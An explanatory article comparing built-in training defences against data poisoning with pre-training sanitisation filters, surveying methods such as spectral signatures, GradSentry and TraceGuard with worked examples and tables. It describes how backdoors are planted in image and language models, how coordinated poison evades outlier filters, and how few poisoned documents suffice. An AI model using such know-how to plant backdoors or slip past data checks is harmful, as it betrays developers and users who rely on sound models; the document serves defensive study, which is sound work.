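# Built-in defences against data poisoning compared with separate data sanitisation

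## Data poisoning and the two places to stop it

Data poisoning means tampering with the data used to train a machine-learning model so that the model misbehaves. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the developer's computers, only a way to slip altered examples into data that someone else will train on. Many developers collect data from sources that strangers can write to, such as web pages, user submissions and shared repositories. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) give the example of a company that floods mailboxes with spam mentioning a competitor's name. The spam filter learns to associate the name with junk, and the competitor's real promotions end up in the spam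 folder.

A developer worried about data poisoning can clean the data before training, or change the training so that it produces a sound model from poisoned data. Changing the training is appealing because, if it works, nobody has to clean the data. Whether this actually saves work depends partly on what counts as "cleaning", a word the literature uses loosely.

### What a poisoned training set contains

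*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, represents the poisoned training set as D′ = D ∪ D_p, where D is the set of clean examples and D_p is the set of poisoned ones. The poisoning rate is the fraction of D′ that is poisoned.

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, 5,000 of them are poisoned and 45,000 are clean. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) use this set-up for most of their tests in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. Their attacker alters images already in the set, so the total stays at 50,000. If the attacker added 5,000 poisoned images to 50,000 clean ones, the set would grow to 55,000 and the rate would be 9.1%. The difference is small here, but it is a reason to check whether a paper's attacker alters or adds images before comparing its poisoning rates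 with another paper's.

Ten per cent is also a high proportion of poisoned data. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) say that an attacker who wants to cause one particular error usually modifies less than 1% of the training data, or fewer than 500 images on CIFAR-10.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to make a model perform badly across the board, which is usually called "indiscriminate" or "availability" poisoning. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells dogs from parrots. If an attacker swaps enough of the labels in the training set, the model starts to get both animals wrong. NIST notes that a developer can usually detect such an attack by watching ordinary performance figures, because the damage is large.

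A targeted attack tries to cause one chosen error. For example, the model classifies almost every dog and parrot correctly but labels one specific photograph of a dog as "parrot". Ordinary testing will not reveal this unless that photograph is in the test set.

A backdoor is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In the dog-and-parrot example, the trigger is a yellow sticker, and the model labels any picture containing it as a parrot. In early experiments, a yellow sticker on a stop sign made a traffic-sign classifier mistake it for a speed limit. A backdoor is more ambitious than a targeted attack because the attacker does not have to choose a victim image in advance. Both attacks leave performance on normal inputs intact, so a developer learns very little about either from a good test score.

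Poisoned examples also vary in how easy they are to detect. The crudest is a picture with the wrong label, which a person can spot by looking at it. In a clean-label attack, every example still carries a correct-looking label. Such attacks can serve any of the goals above. NIST describes a realistic setting in which attackers submit files to a malware-analysis service, and antivirus software they do not control assigns the labels. With images, the changes can be too slight for a person to notice, so human checking of data and labels does not help, as Yang and colleagues stress.

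Clean-label backdoors are stealthier but typically need more poisoned examples, according to NIST. When Zhao and Wressnegger tested one, they poisoned at least half of the images in the attacker's target class.

### Two kinds of defence, and how to tell them apart

*Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, by Ding, Yang and Huang, describes two kinds of defence for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. The defender can remove outliers and then run an existing learning algorithm on the remaining data, or design an algorithm that tolerates outliers. NIST divides defences against availability poisoning in the same way.

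A sanitisation pipeline is a separate stage that removes or rewrites suspect data before the final model is trained. One early method, Reject On Negative Impact, tests examples one by one and leaves out any that lower the model's accuracy when added to the training set. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also includes methods that repair suspicious examples by removing the trigger.

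A built-in defence changes the training procedure. The developer might train several models on the suspect data and combine their predictions by voting, or use a "trimmed" loss, which leaves the worst-fitting examples out of the error that training minimises. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) defines these defences as methods that obtain clean models even when they train on malicious data.

The labels papers give their own methods are a poor guide to where a defence acts. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) classes poison filters as "passive" defence, while *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) classes data cleaning as "active" defence. "Training-time defence" is too broad to help, since in Wang and Luan's survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), it covers nearly everything by including methods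 that act before or during optimisation.

A more useful test is whether the method leaves the developer with a cleaned dataset that any later model can use. If it does, the method is sanitisation. If it only changes how one model is trained, it is a built-in defence. The distinction affects how much computation is needed, because one cleaned dataset can serve many models, whereas a built-in defence has to run again for each of them.

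Some methods combine a built-in defence with data sanitisation. Zhao and Wressnegger propose one called HARVEY, which they present as a training-time defence. It relies on the fact that models tend to learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones. HARVEY first trains a model normally on the suspect data and treats the half that the model fits best as probably poisoned. It then trains a second model, over many rounds, to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible and unlearn everything else, and uses that model to split the data more sharply. A further pass recovers clean images that were wrongly grouped with the poisoned ones. Finally, HARVEY trains a model normally on the remaining images. The developer could train a different model on those images instead, so HARVEY contains a sanitisation stage.

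Other cases are closer to the line between the two kinds of defence. Ding and colleagues mention regression methods that discard outliers while fitting the model, so that selection and fitting are one calculation. EPIC, the method of Yang and colleagues, also drops examples during training. One could list the examples that remain, but the list would reflect one model's training run. *P2P* (2025), a defence for language models, adds the defender's own harmless triggers to some training examples and relabels them to steer what the model learns. It works entirely by changing the data, but it leaves the attacker's poison in place. It produces no cleaned dataset, so under the test it is a built-in defence.

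### Four measures, and the kinds of overhead

Two of the usual measures describe the trained model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and attack success rate is the share of test cases in which it does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) measures attack success rate by putting the trigger into every test image except those that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, because classifying those correctly would count as a success even if the trigger had no effect. This leaves 9,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

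The other two describe a filter. The detection rate (also "recall" or "true-positive rate") is the share of poisoned examples the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples it wrongly flags. Many papers instead report precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, but anyone who knows the poisoning rate can convert one into the other.

The table shows all four together, using Zhao and Wressnegger's results for CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. They used a common image network (ResNet18) and an attack called Blend, which mixes the trigger faintly into the picture. They also ran D-ST, an earlier defence, for comparison. The image counts and false-positive rates are calculated here from their precision and recall.

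| | No defence | D-ST | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images flagged, of 5,000 | – | about 4,930 | 5,000 |
| Clean images flagged, of 45,000 | – | about 28,860 | about 2,160 |
| Detection rate | – | 98.6% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | – | 64% | 4.8% |
| Clean accuracy | 94.0% | 89.9% | 93.4% |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 55.5% | 0.6% |

The undefended model looks excellent on clean accuracy and obeys the trigger every time. D-ST's detection rate of 98.6% looks excellent too, but about 70 poisoned images got past it, and the resulting model still did the attacker's bidding in more than half of the test cases. It also set aside nearly two thirds of the good data. (These are figures for a rival method, from the people who built HARVEY, though they say they used its published settings.)

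Seventy leftover poisoned images are not always enough for an attack to succeed. Against another attack, WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, HARVEY missed about 73 poisoned images, but the attack success rate was only 1.2%. A developer therefore cannot judge from the detection rate alone whether the model is safe. A built-in defence that never flags anything has no detection rate, so any comparison of the two kinds of defence has to use attack success rate and clean accuracy.

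None of these measures covers a defence's whole overhead, which is every burden it adds beyond those of ordinary training. The defence uses extra computing time and electricity. It also takes labour, which is easier to forget, because somebody has to inspect doubtful examples or put together a set known to be clean. Good data can be removed with the bad, and *SAGE* (2026) describes this over-filtering as common in filters that have no verified examples to go by. The model may also lose accuracy or become slower to use, as with the defences in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) that slow responses by rewriting each input before a language model answers it.

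### The claim, and what papers actually assert

The claim to test is that a built-in defence avoids the overhead of sanitisation. Papers usually make narrower claims, which are not all the same.

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks during training, to poisoned data. Its claimed advantage is that developers can train without identifying the poisoned data points or having a stock of clean data. If this holds, they don't need to build a detection stage and lose no good data to false positives. However, Yang and colleagues describe the method as computationally prohibitive for standard training pipelines.

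Zhao and Wressnegger call HARVEY's ability to work without clean reference data its most important feature. The method still consists of identifying poison, but it saves the labour of verifying clean examples, which can be considerable. *SAGE* lists defences that need anything from 100 verified clean examples to a fifth of the training set, or 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. For De-Pois, the defence at the top of that range, accuracy in telling poison from clean data falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrinks towards 0.5%, so developers cannot always save labour by verifying less. HARVEY has no such advantage over the many filters that also need no reference set.

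Yang and colleagues say that EPIC can be applied "very efficiently during the training", needs no clean pre-trained model and is not tied to one attack. It still finds and discards suspect examples, so, like sanitisation, it risks losing good data, even if it takes little extra compute.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* presents a further variant, for language models, which it claims neutralises backdoors without prior knowledge of the attacker's trigger or the behaviour it sets off. This would save defenders an investigation, but the claim is as much about the range of attacks the defence works against as about the effort it saves.

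These assertions are independent. A method can do without reference data and still take far longer to train, or add almost nothing to training time and still discard good examples. For the broad claim to hold, the same method would have to reduce detection work, labour and compute together, without lowering accuracy or letting more attacks through. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) argues for part of this standard explicitly, saying that a defence should not significantly increase training time and that performance must not decline even when the training data is not poisoned. The second condition matters because developers usually don't know whether their data is poisoned.

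## Cleaning the data before training: the steps and their price

A sanitisation pipeline usually has four steps. The developer gives every training example a suspicion score, picks a threshold, removes or rewrites the examples above it, and trains the final model on the result. The threshold determines how much good data is removed or rewritten along with the bad. The developer would have done the final training run anyway, so the extra compute depends largely on where the scores come from. Some filters need a model trained on the suspect data, while others use an existing model or a set of examples that somebody has checked.

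### Scores from a model trained on the suspect data

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced one of the standard filters. Before a network assigns a label to an image, it converts the image into a list of numbers, called its internal representation. The trigger strongly predicts the attacker's label, so a network that has learnt the backdoor tends to represent the trigger strongly. This places the representations of poisoned images some distance from those of clean images with the same label. The method failed when Tran and colleagues tried it on raw pixels, where the signal is too weak.

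The developer first trains a network on the whole suspect dataset. For each class, the developer then collects the representation R(x) of every image x, subtracts the class mean R̄, and finds v, the direction along which these centred representations vary most (the "top singular vector"). Each image is scored by its squared projection onto that direction, ((R(x) − R̄)·v)². If the developer thinks at most ε images are poisoned, they remove the 1.5ε highest-scoring images from every class and retrain the network from scratch on the rest.

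Suppose a class labelled "bird" has ten images and each representation has only two numbers. Four clean images sit at (1, 2), four more at (1, 4), and two poisoned images at (6, 3). The class mean is (2, 3). Subtracting it moves the clean images to (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) and the poisoned ones to (4, 0). The squared first coordinates add up to 40 and the squared second coordinates to 8, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the top singular direction is the first axis. Each clean image scores 1 and each poisoned image scores 16. With ε = 2, the developer removes three images, both poisoned ones and one clean one.

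Real classes are less tidy, and the gap between the two groups has to be wide. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is now the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. The proof requires the means to be about 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 24.5σ apart if 1% is. The method can work with smaller gaps, but the formula shows why sparse poison is harder to find.

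In tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, each with a small coloured mark as the trigger. In the main results, the attack succeeded on 74% to 99.9% of triggered test images before filtering. One round of removal often caught every poisoned image, and after retraining, the attack's success rate was never more than a percentage point above that of a network trained on clean data. The filter missed the most poisoned images (57 of 250) in the run with the 74% success rate, probably because a network that has only partly learnt a trigger represents it less strongly.

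Meeting the removal quota means discarding many clean images. Applied as written, with an allowance of 250 poisoned images, the procedure removes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 images removed are clean.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the suspect data, then record the activity of its last hidden layer for every example. They compress each record to ten numbers and split every class into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

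However, k-means returns two clusters whether or not a class contains poison, so the developer still has to work out which clusters are bad. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- **Cluster size.** Clean classes tend to split roughly in half, while a poisoned class has one small cluster. But one clean class split 30/70 and one poisoned class split 29/71.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned classes usually scored higher, but the lowest scored 0.09 and some clean classes reached 0.11.
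- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The developer trains a new model without the doubtful cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. Clean examples mostly get the label they came with. Poisoned examples mostly get their original class, because the new model never learnt the trigger. This gave the right answer in all ten classes tested.

The most reliable of these checks is also the one that requires another training run.

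Both methods therefore roughly double the compute needed for training, and exclusionary reclassification adds more. If activation clustering finds no poisoned cluster, the developer can keep the first model without retraining. Spectral signatures removes its quota of examples whether or not the data is poisoned, so it always leads to a second run. That run hardly matters for a small image classifier, but it could be most of the expense for a large model. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code, and the procedure still begins by training a model on the suspect set.

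### Scores from a model that already exists

A developer who fine-tunes a language model already has a trained model. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses that model to score the fine-tuning data before fine-tuning begins.

GradSentry filters examples using their gradients. An example's gradient describes how the model's weights would have to change for the model to do better on that example. GradSentry computes the gradient for the model's final layer only and never applies the change. It keeps an eighth of the rows and columns to save time, then extracts the 16 largest singular values, which measure how much of the gradient points in each of its main directions. It divides each value by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆. The score is the entropy of these shares, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, divided by log 16 so that it lies between 0 and 1. If a single direction accounts for the whole gradient,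 the score is 0. Two equal directions give 0.25, four give 0.5, and sixteen give 1.

Poisoned examples tend to score higher. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is because each one has to teach both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response, which spreads the gradient over more directions. GradSentry sets the threshold at the lowest point between the clean and poisoned peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there aren't two clear peaks.

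Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B, an open language model, with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. The datasets had between 3,401 and 5,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack success rate fell from between 50% and 99.5% to zero. Filtering took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or 99 to 209 seconds per dataset. Of two other filters, which cluster examples, GraCeFul took 194 to 584 seconds per dataset and CUBE took 249 to 964 seconds.

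The share of clean data that GradSentry removed depended heavily on the dataset. On WebQA, a set of questions from web searches, the reported scores imply that it removed roughly 250 to 300 clean examples, or 8% to 10% of the clean data, along with 340 poisoned ones. On the other three datasets, it removed 0.6% or less of the clean data.

Another limitation is that every attack in the 16 combinations, whatever its trigger, trained the model to produce the same output, an invitation to click on a malicious link. Poison that teaches a plausible wrong answer might leave a fainter trace in the final layer, but none of these tests included it.

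In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) deal with a different kind of data, pairs of images and text. They reason that a small amount of poison can change a model only if many of the poisoned examples push it in the same direction. Such examples should have something in common, even if each looks fine by itself.

TraceGuard looks for these common patterns with CLIP, a public model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers. For each pair, it finds the ten most similar images and checks whether their captions are also similar, then does the reverse, starting from the caption. It also measures how often phrases in the caption recur across the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase would make the caption fit its neighbours better. It uses these measurements to rank the pairs in five ways, then counts how many rankings place each pair in the top 10%.

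TraceGuard sets the threshold from the same counts. For each fraction p on a fixed list, it takes the top p of the data and calculates c, the average count inside that group minus the average outside. It picks the fraction with the highest value of p(c − 2), provided that c is at least 1. If c were 4 for the top 5% of pairs and 2.5 for the top 10%, the values would be 0.10 and 0.05, and the filter would start from the top 5%. It then adjusts this group by looking for unusual phrases that its members share, or for a sharp drop in their measurements.

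Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. VDC, the filter with the next best detection rate, removed 46.9% of the poisoned pairs and 23.0% of the clean ones. Models trained on the data filtered by TraceGuard scored 1% or lower on the attack measure in 13 of the 19 configurations. Against an attack called BadCLIP++, TraceGuard brought the attack success rate down to about 4%, while removing the same number of pairs at random left it above 87%, so the reduction isn't just an effect of having less data.

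Filtering can reduce accuracy substantially even when it removes little clean data. Against MP-Nav, TraceGuard removed only 4.5% of the clean data, but performance on ordinary inputs fell by 14 percentage points. When Li and colleagues used the true poison labels to remove the same amount of data, performance fell by 17 points, so a more accurate filter would apparently not have avoided the loss.

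TraceGuard does not need to train the model it protects. Its most compute-intensive steps are running CLIP over the dataset and searching for neighbours. The time needed to extract representations and compute initial scores grew roughly in proportion to dataset size, up to about 600,000 examples.

### Examples that somebody has checked

Many defences compare the suspect data with a reference set that the developer knows to be clean. Such a set has to be almost perfectly pure. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, slipped a few bad examples into the reference sets of five defences:

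| Defence | Size of reference set | Measure | Pure set | Bad examples added | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 | Detection rate | 99.95% | 1 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 1,000 | Skill at spotting backdoored models (50% is chance) | 99.92% | 10 | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | Attack success rate | 18.83% | 30 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | 1,000 | Attack success rate | 12.58% | 8 | 81.82% |
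| MW-Net | 100 | Clean accuracy | 91.18% | 20 | 81.84% |

A single poisoned image was enough to ruin the frequency detector, so it is very risky to assume that a random sample is clean. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, a sample of 100 images has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned image.

The table also shows that some methods other than sanitisation pipelines need checked data. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU need it to repair a model after training, and MW-Net needs it to cope with wrong labels during training, so a built-in defence can also require the work of checking data.

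Checking the reference set by eye doesn't guarantee that it's clean either. Zeng and colleagues found that people are good but not perfect at spotting wrong labels, and little better than chance at spotting clean-label poison. According to *SAGE*, which summarises this experiment, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the clean-label poisoned images.

Meta-Sift, a method from Zeng and colleagues, finds the reference set automatically. A model trained on clean data should do badly on poisoned data, because tampering changes the distribution of the examples. Meta-Sift therefore searches for the split of the dataset that produces the highest error when a model is trained on one part and tested on the other. Trying every split would be impossible, so it gives each example an adjustable weight instead. It repeats the process on slightly altered copies of the data to make the selection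 more reliable. Zeng and colleagues report that the selected examples were all clean under a wide range of attacks.

Finding some clean examples is much easier than finding all the poisoned ones. When *SAGE* used Meta-Sift's ranking as a filter, discarding the 1,000 most suspicious images removed at most 105 of 500 poisoned images. This isn't quite a fair test, since Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to supply a small reference set for other defences.

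The filter proposed in *SAGE* (October 2026) needs far fewer checked examples, but some of them must be poisoned. For CIFAR-10 it uses 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. The developer first trains a network on a separate public dataset so that images with the same label get similar representations. The filter then gives each suspect image a score between 0 and 1, which is the confirmed poisons' share of the total weight of the 22 checked images. A checked image with similarity s to the suspect image has weight exp(τs), where τ is learnt in training. The filter removes images that score 0.5 or more.

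If τ were 10, an image with similarity 0.9 to both confirmed poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images would score 0.67, and the filter would remove it. If only its similarity to the poisons changed, to 0.8, the image would score 0.42 and the filter would keep it.

This filter found an average of at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every setting when tested against three clean-label attacks that use no trigger. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total, at most 2% of the dataset. Training the network took about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and scoring 50,000 images took 4 minutes. The developer can reuse the network on other datasets, so only the scoring has to be repeated. The filter was less successful against clean-label backdoors, which are among the attacks that survive filtering.

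Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points, with the largest losses in models trained from scratch. These losses are hard to attribute to the removed images, because accuracy also fell by about 5 points in the same tests when another filter, Deep k-NN, removed as few as 205 images.

The figure of 22 understates the work involved, because somebody has to find the two poisons. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, a perfect inspector would have to look at about 200 random images to find two, and an inspector who missed 86% of the poisons would need to look at more than 1,400. The filter also removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when the clean examples weren't balanced across the classes, several times as many as when they were. A developer who has already investigated an attack may have some confirmed poisons, and would then need little extra work to use the method.

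Conventional detectors can require much more data. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* trains ordinary classifiers to recognise poisoned images using features from an existing model, ImageBind. It trains them on 10% to 50% of the data.

### Rewriting instead of removing

A developer can also try to repair suspect examples and keep them, most simply by correcting their labels. When Chen and colleagues identified a poisoned cluster of digits, they relabelled the images with their original class and continued training the existing model on them. This took 14 epochs (passes through the data) on the repaired images alone, compared with 80 epochs on the full dataset to retrain from scratch. The model had first been trained on data that was 33% poisoned, and its error rate in each class fell from 31–35% to 1.6% or less.

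That saving depends on knowing both which images are poisoned and which class they came from. Exclusionary reclassification can identify the original class, but it requires training another model. Relabelling also doesn't help with clean-label poison, where the label was never wrong, so the developer has to change the example itself. DataElixir, which Li and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, reconstructs poisoned images with a diffusion model (the kind used in image generators) and assigns them new labels.

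*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) proposes rewriting every sample. The developer then doesn't have to decide which samples are suspicious, so a poisoned sample can't be left unchanged because detection missed it. But the work of rewriting extends to all the clean samples too, and if rewriting loses useful detail, it does so across the whole dataset.

### What filters remove when there is no poison

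Most of these results come from datasets that the researchers poisoned themselves, but a developer's data may well be clean. Zhao and colleagues also ran three filters on clean datasets. The table gives the share of examples that each filter removed, calculated from the share it kept.

| Dataset | GradSentry | GraCeFul | CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 10.6% | 47.5% | 20.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 0.1% | 4.3% | 33.8% |
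| CoQA | 0.1% | 22.4% | 43.2% |
| NQ | 0.6% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Average | 2.8% | 20.6% | 26.6% |

When 10% of the WebQA dataset was poisoned, the reported scores imply that GraCeFul flagged no clean examples. When none of the data was poisoned, it removed nearly half of it. A clustering filter separates out a group of examples that differ from the rest. If there are no poisoned examples to form that group, it may split the clean examples along an ordinary difference instead. A low false-positive rate on poisoned data is therefore weak evidence of how a filter will behave on clean data.

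GradSentry does much better, but its average may not hold for other models. When there is no poisoned peak, it generally uses its fixed threshold of 0.7. Zhao and colleagues found that the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 for some language models to about 0.80 for others, which suggests that 0.7 could remove more clean data for models with the higher best threshold.

TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of clean datasets that came from a single source, and 20% of one that mixed several sources. A developer who collects data from the web is likely to have mixed sources. TraceGuard removes clean data partly because its procedure always removes something. If none of the fractions on its list meets the conditions, it uses the smallest. Spectral signatures has the same problem, because it removes its quota of 3,750 images, or 7.5% of CIFAR-10, even if every image is clean.

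The *SAGE* filter is an exception because a clean dataset has no poisons to confirm, so every image scores zero and the filter removes nothing. It would also remove nothing from a poisoned dataset if the inspectors failed to find any poison.

### Filtering at pretraining scale

The experiments so far involve thousands or hundreds of thousands of examples, far fewer than the datasets used to pretrain large models. LAION-5B, a public collection of images and captions from the web, has 5.85 billion pairs, nearly 10,000 times the largest dataset on which Li and colleagues timed TraceGuard. At GradSentry's speed of 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, processing a billion examples would take between 230 and 580 days. A developer could finish sooner by dividing the work among many machines, but would still pay for the same total computing time.

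Building the dataset may already include some of this work. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* describes the LAION pipeline, which starts with 20 to 30 billion candidate pairs, removes broken and duplicate items, then runs CLIP on the rest and discards pairs whose image and text don't match. The finished dataset includes the CLIP representations, so a filter such as TraceGuard could in principle reuse them and run only the neighbour search and scoring, though nobody has shown that its detection still works at that size.

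The best-known figure for the compute needed to filter text comes from work that was not aimed at poisoning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the pretraining data of language models. They screened every document against a list of terms and passed only those containing a listed term to a trained classifier, which is slower but judges the content more accurately. Most documents never reached the classifier, and both filters together used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

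This filter removed hazardous knowledge rather than poison. Documents about dangerous pathogens tend to contain recognisable words, so a first stage that needs little computation can safely let most other documents through. A developer looking for poison usually doesn't know the trigger, and a clean-label example may contain no words that a list could catch. The figure shows that screening an entire pretraining dataset can be practical when a test for the unwanted material needs little computation, but no such test is known to work across poisoning attacks.

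## What filtering lets through

A filter can catch every attack in a test and still miss one nobody has thought of yet. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) tried to address this by calculating the most damage any attack could do to a model trained on filtered data.

### The guarantee a filter can give

In their set-up, the attacker wants to make a classifier less accurate overall. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds εn poisoned examples to n clean ones. An ε of 0.3 means 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, so about 23% of the combined data is poisoned.

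The defender chooses a "feasible set" F and discards every example outside it. Steinhardt and colleagues combined two rules to define F. The sphere rule discards examples that are too far from the average of their class. The slab rule does the same but measures distance only along the line joining the two class averages.

If the attacker can't influence F, the damage has a limit. Any poisoned example that passes the filter lies inside F, so its loss (the error that training tries to minimise) is no higher than that of the worst point in F. For a model with parameters θ, this gives

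U(θ) = (average loss on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss of any point in F).

Training minimises the total loss on the clean data and the surviving poison. The minimum can't exceed U(θ) for any θ, because it is taken over every θ. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean data alone can't exceed U(θ) either. The smallest U(θ) the defender can find is therefore an upper limit on the loss on the clean data, whatever the attacker does.

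Suppose some model has an average clean loss of 0.02 and the worst point in F has a loss of 1.5. With ε = 0.03, U is 0.02 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.065. Under the loss function in these tests, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the trained model would get at most 6.5% of the clean examples wrong. With ε = 0.3, U would be 0.47, which guarantees very little. A stricter filter that cut the worst loss to 0.2 would lower U to 0.08.

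The guarantee is approximate. It assumes that the clean training data resembles the data the model will be used on, and that the filter doesn't discard clean examples needed for training. It doesn't cover neural networks, because their training may not find the lowest loss. The defender also needs the clean dataset to calculate the guarantee, so they can use it to assess a filter at the design stage but not to certify a model trained on suspect data.

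Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class averages, which the poison couldn't affect, and tested it on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. No attack they tried pushed the error rate above 4%, even with ε = 0.3, and the calculated upper limits were 7% and 10%. The same kind of filter did much worse on IMDB, where the model had to classify reviews as positive or negative. With ε = 0.03, an attack raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to the reviewer's opinion, which leaves the attacker a lot of room inside F.

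A developer with suspect data doesn't know the true class averages and has to estimate them from the poisoned dataset. With a filter based on these estimates, the two image tasks were still safe for ε up to 0.05. At ε = 0.3, the poison shifted the estimated averages and therefore the feasible set, and the error rate rose from about 1% to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish.

### Poison that isn't an outlier

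Such a high proportion of poison is unrealistic for most attackers. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) limited the attacker to adding 3% poison and tested five filters. Two were the sphere and slab rules, using averages estimated from the poisoned data. Of the other three, one discarded examples far from their nearest neighbours, one discarded examples that a model trained on the whole dataset fitted badly, and one discarded examples that didn't follow the main directions of variation in the data. Each filter discarded 5% of each class, so it removed more examples in total than the attacker had added.

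The attacks still raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a set of Enron emails that the model had to sort into spam and non-spam, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The Enron training set has 4,137 emails, so adding 3% poisoned data means adding only about 124 emails. Koh and colleagues also tried older attacks, whose designers hadn't considered filters, and none of them got past the same five defences. A developer who tested a filter only against the older attacks would have concluded that it worked.

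Outlier detection relies on bad examples being unusual. This is reasonable for faults that arise independently, such as errors from a broken sensor, but an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples so that they resemble one another and each has close neighbours. A model is also more likely to fit them, because fitting one means fitting the whole group, and the group may become one of the main directions of variation in the data. The examples would stand out against clean data, but the filter has only the mixed dataset to compare them with.

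The sphere and slab rules are harder to fool in this way, because a small group of examples hardly moves a class average. But an example can lie inside the permitted region and still pull the model in the wrong direction. Both rules did limit the damage. Koh and colleagues describe the sphere rule as essential, and the slab rule lowered the error rate by a few percentage points. The attacks would have been just as effective without the filters based on neighbours and on directions of variation, so adding more filters to a pipeline doesn't necessarily make it safer.

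In the same study, Koh and colleagues found that more regularisation can make a model more vulnerable to poisoning. Regularisation is a standard adjustment to training that reduces the effect any single example can have on the model. It is appealing as a built-in defence because of this effect and because it adds almost no compute. However, a more regularised model has less freedom to fit a few poisoned examples without changing how it treats everything else.

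These attacks had some unrealistic advantages. The attacker knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set, and the models were simple linear classifiers. The results also varied by dataset. In one set of tests with 3% poison, the error rate rose from 1% to 8% on the dog and fish dataset but barely changed on the digits dataset.

### The detection rate a filter needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that bigger datasets aren't harder to poison, because attackers need roughly the same number of poison samples whatever the dataset's size. If they needed a fixed percentage, such as three per cent, poisoning a large language model would take an enormous amount of text.

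Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

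In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate.

If an attacker plants n documents and a filter detects a fraction r of them, n(1 − r) remain on average. To leave no more than m, the filter needs a detection rate of at least 1 − m/n. The table applies this formula to the two document counts from the experiments, 250 (enough for a backdoor) and 100 (too few).

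| Documents planted | Detection rate that leaves 250 | Detection rate that leaves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 60% |
| 500 | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.9% |

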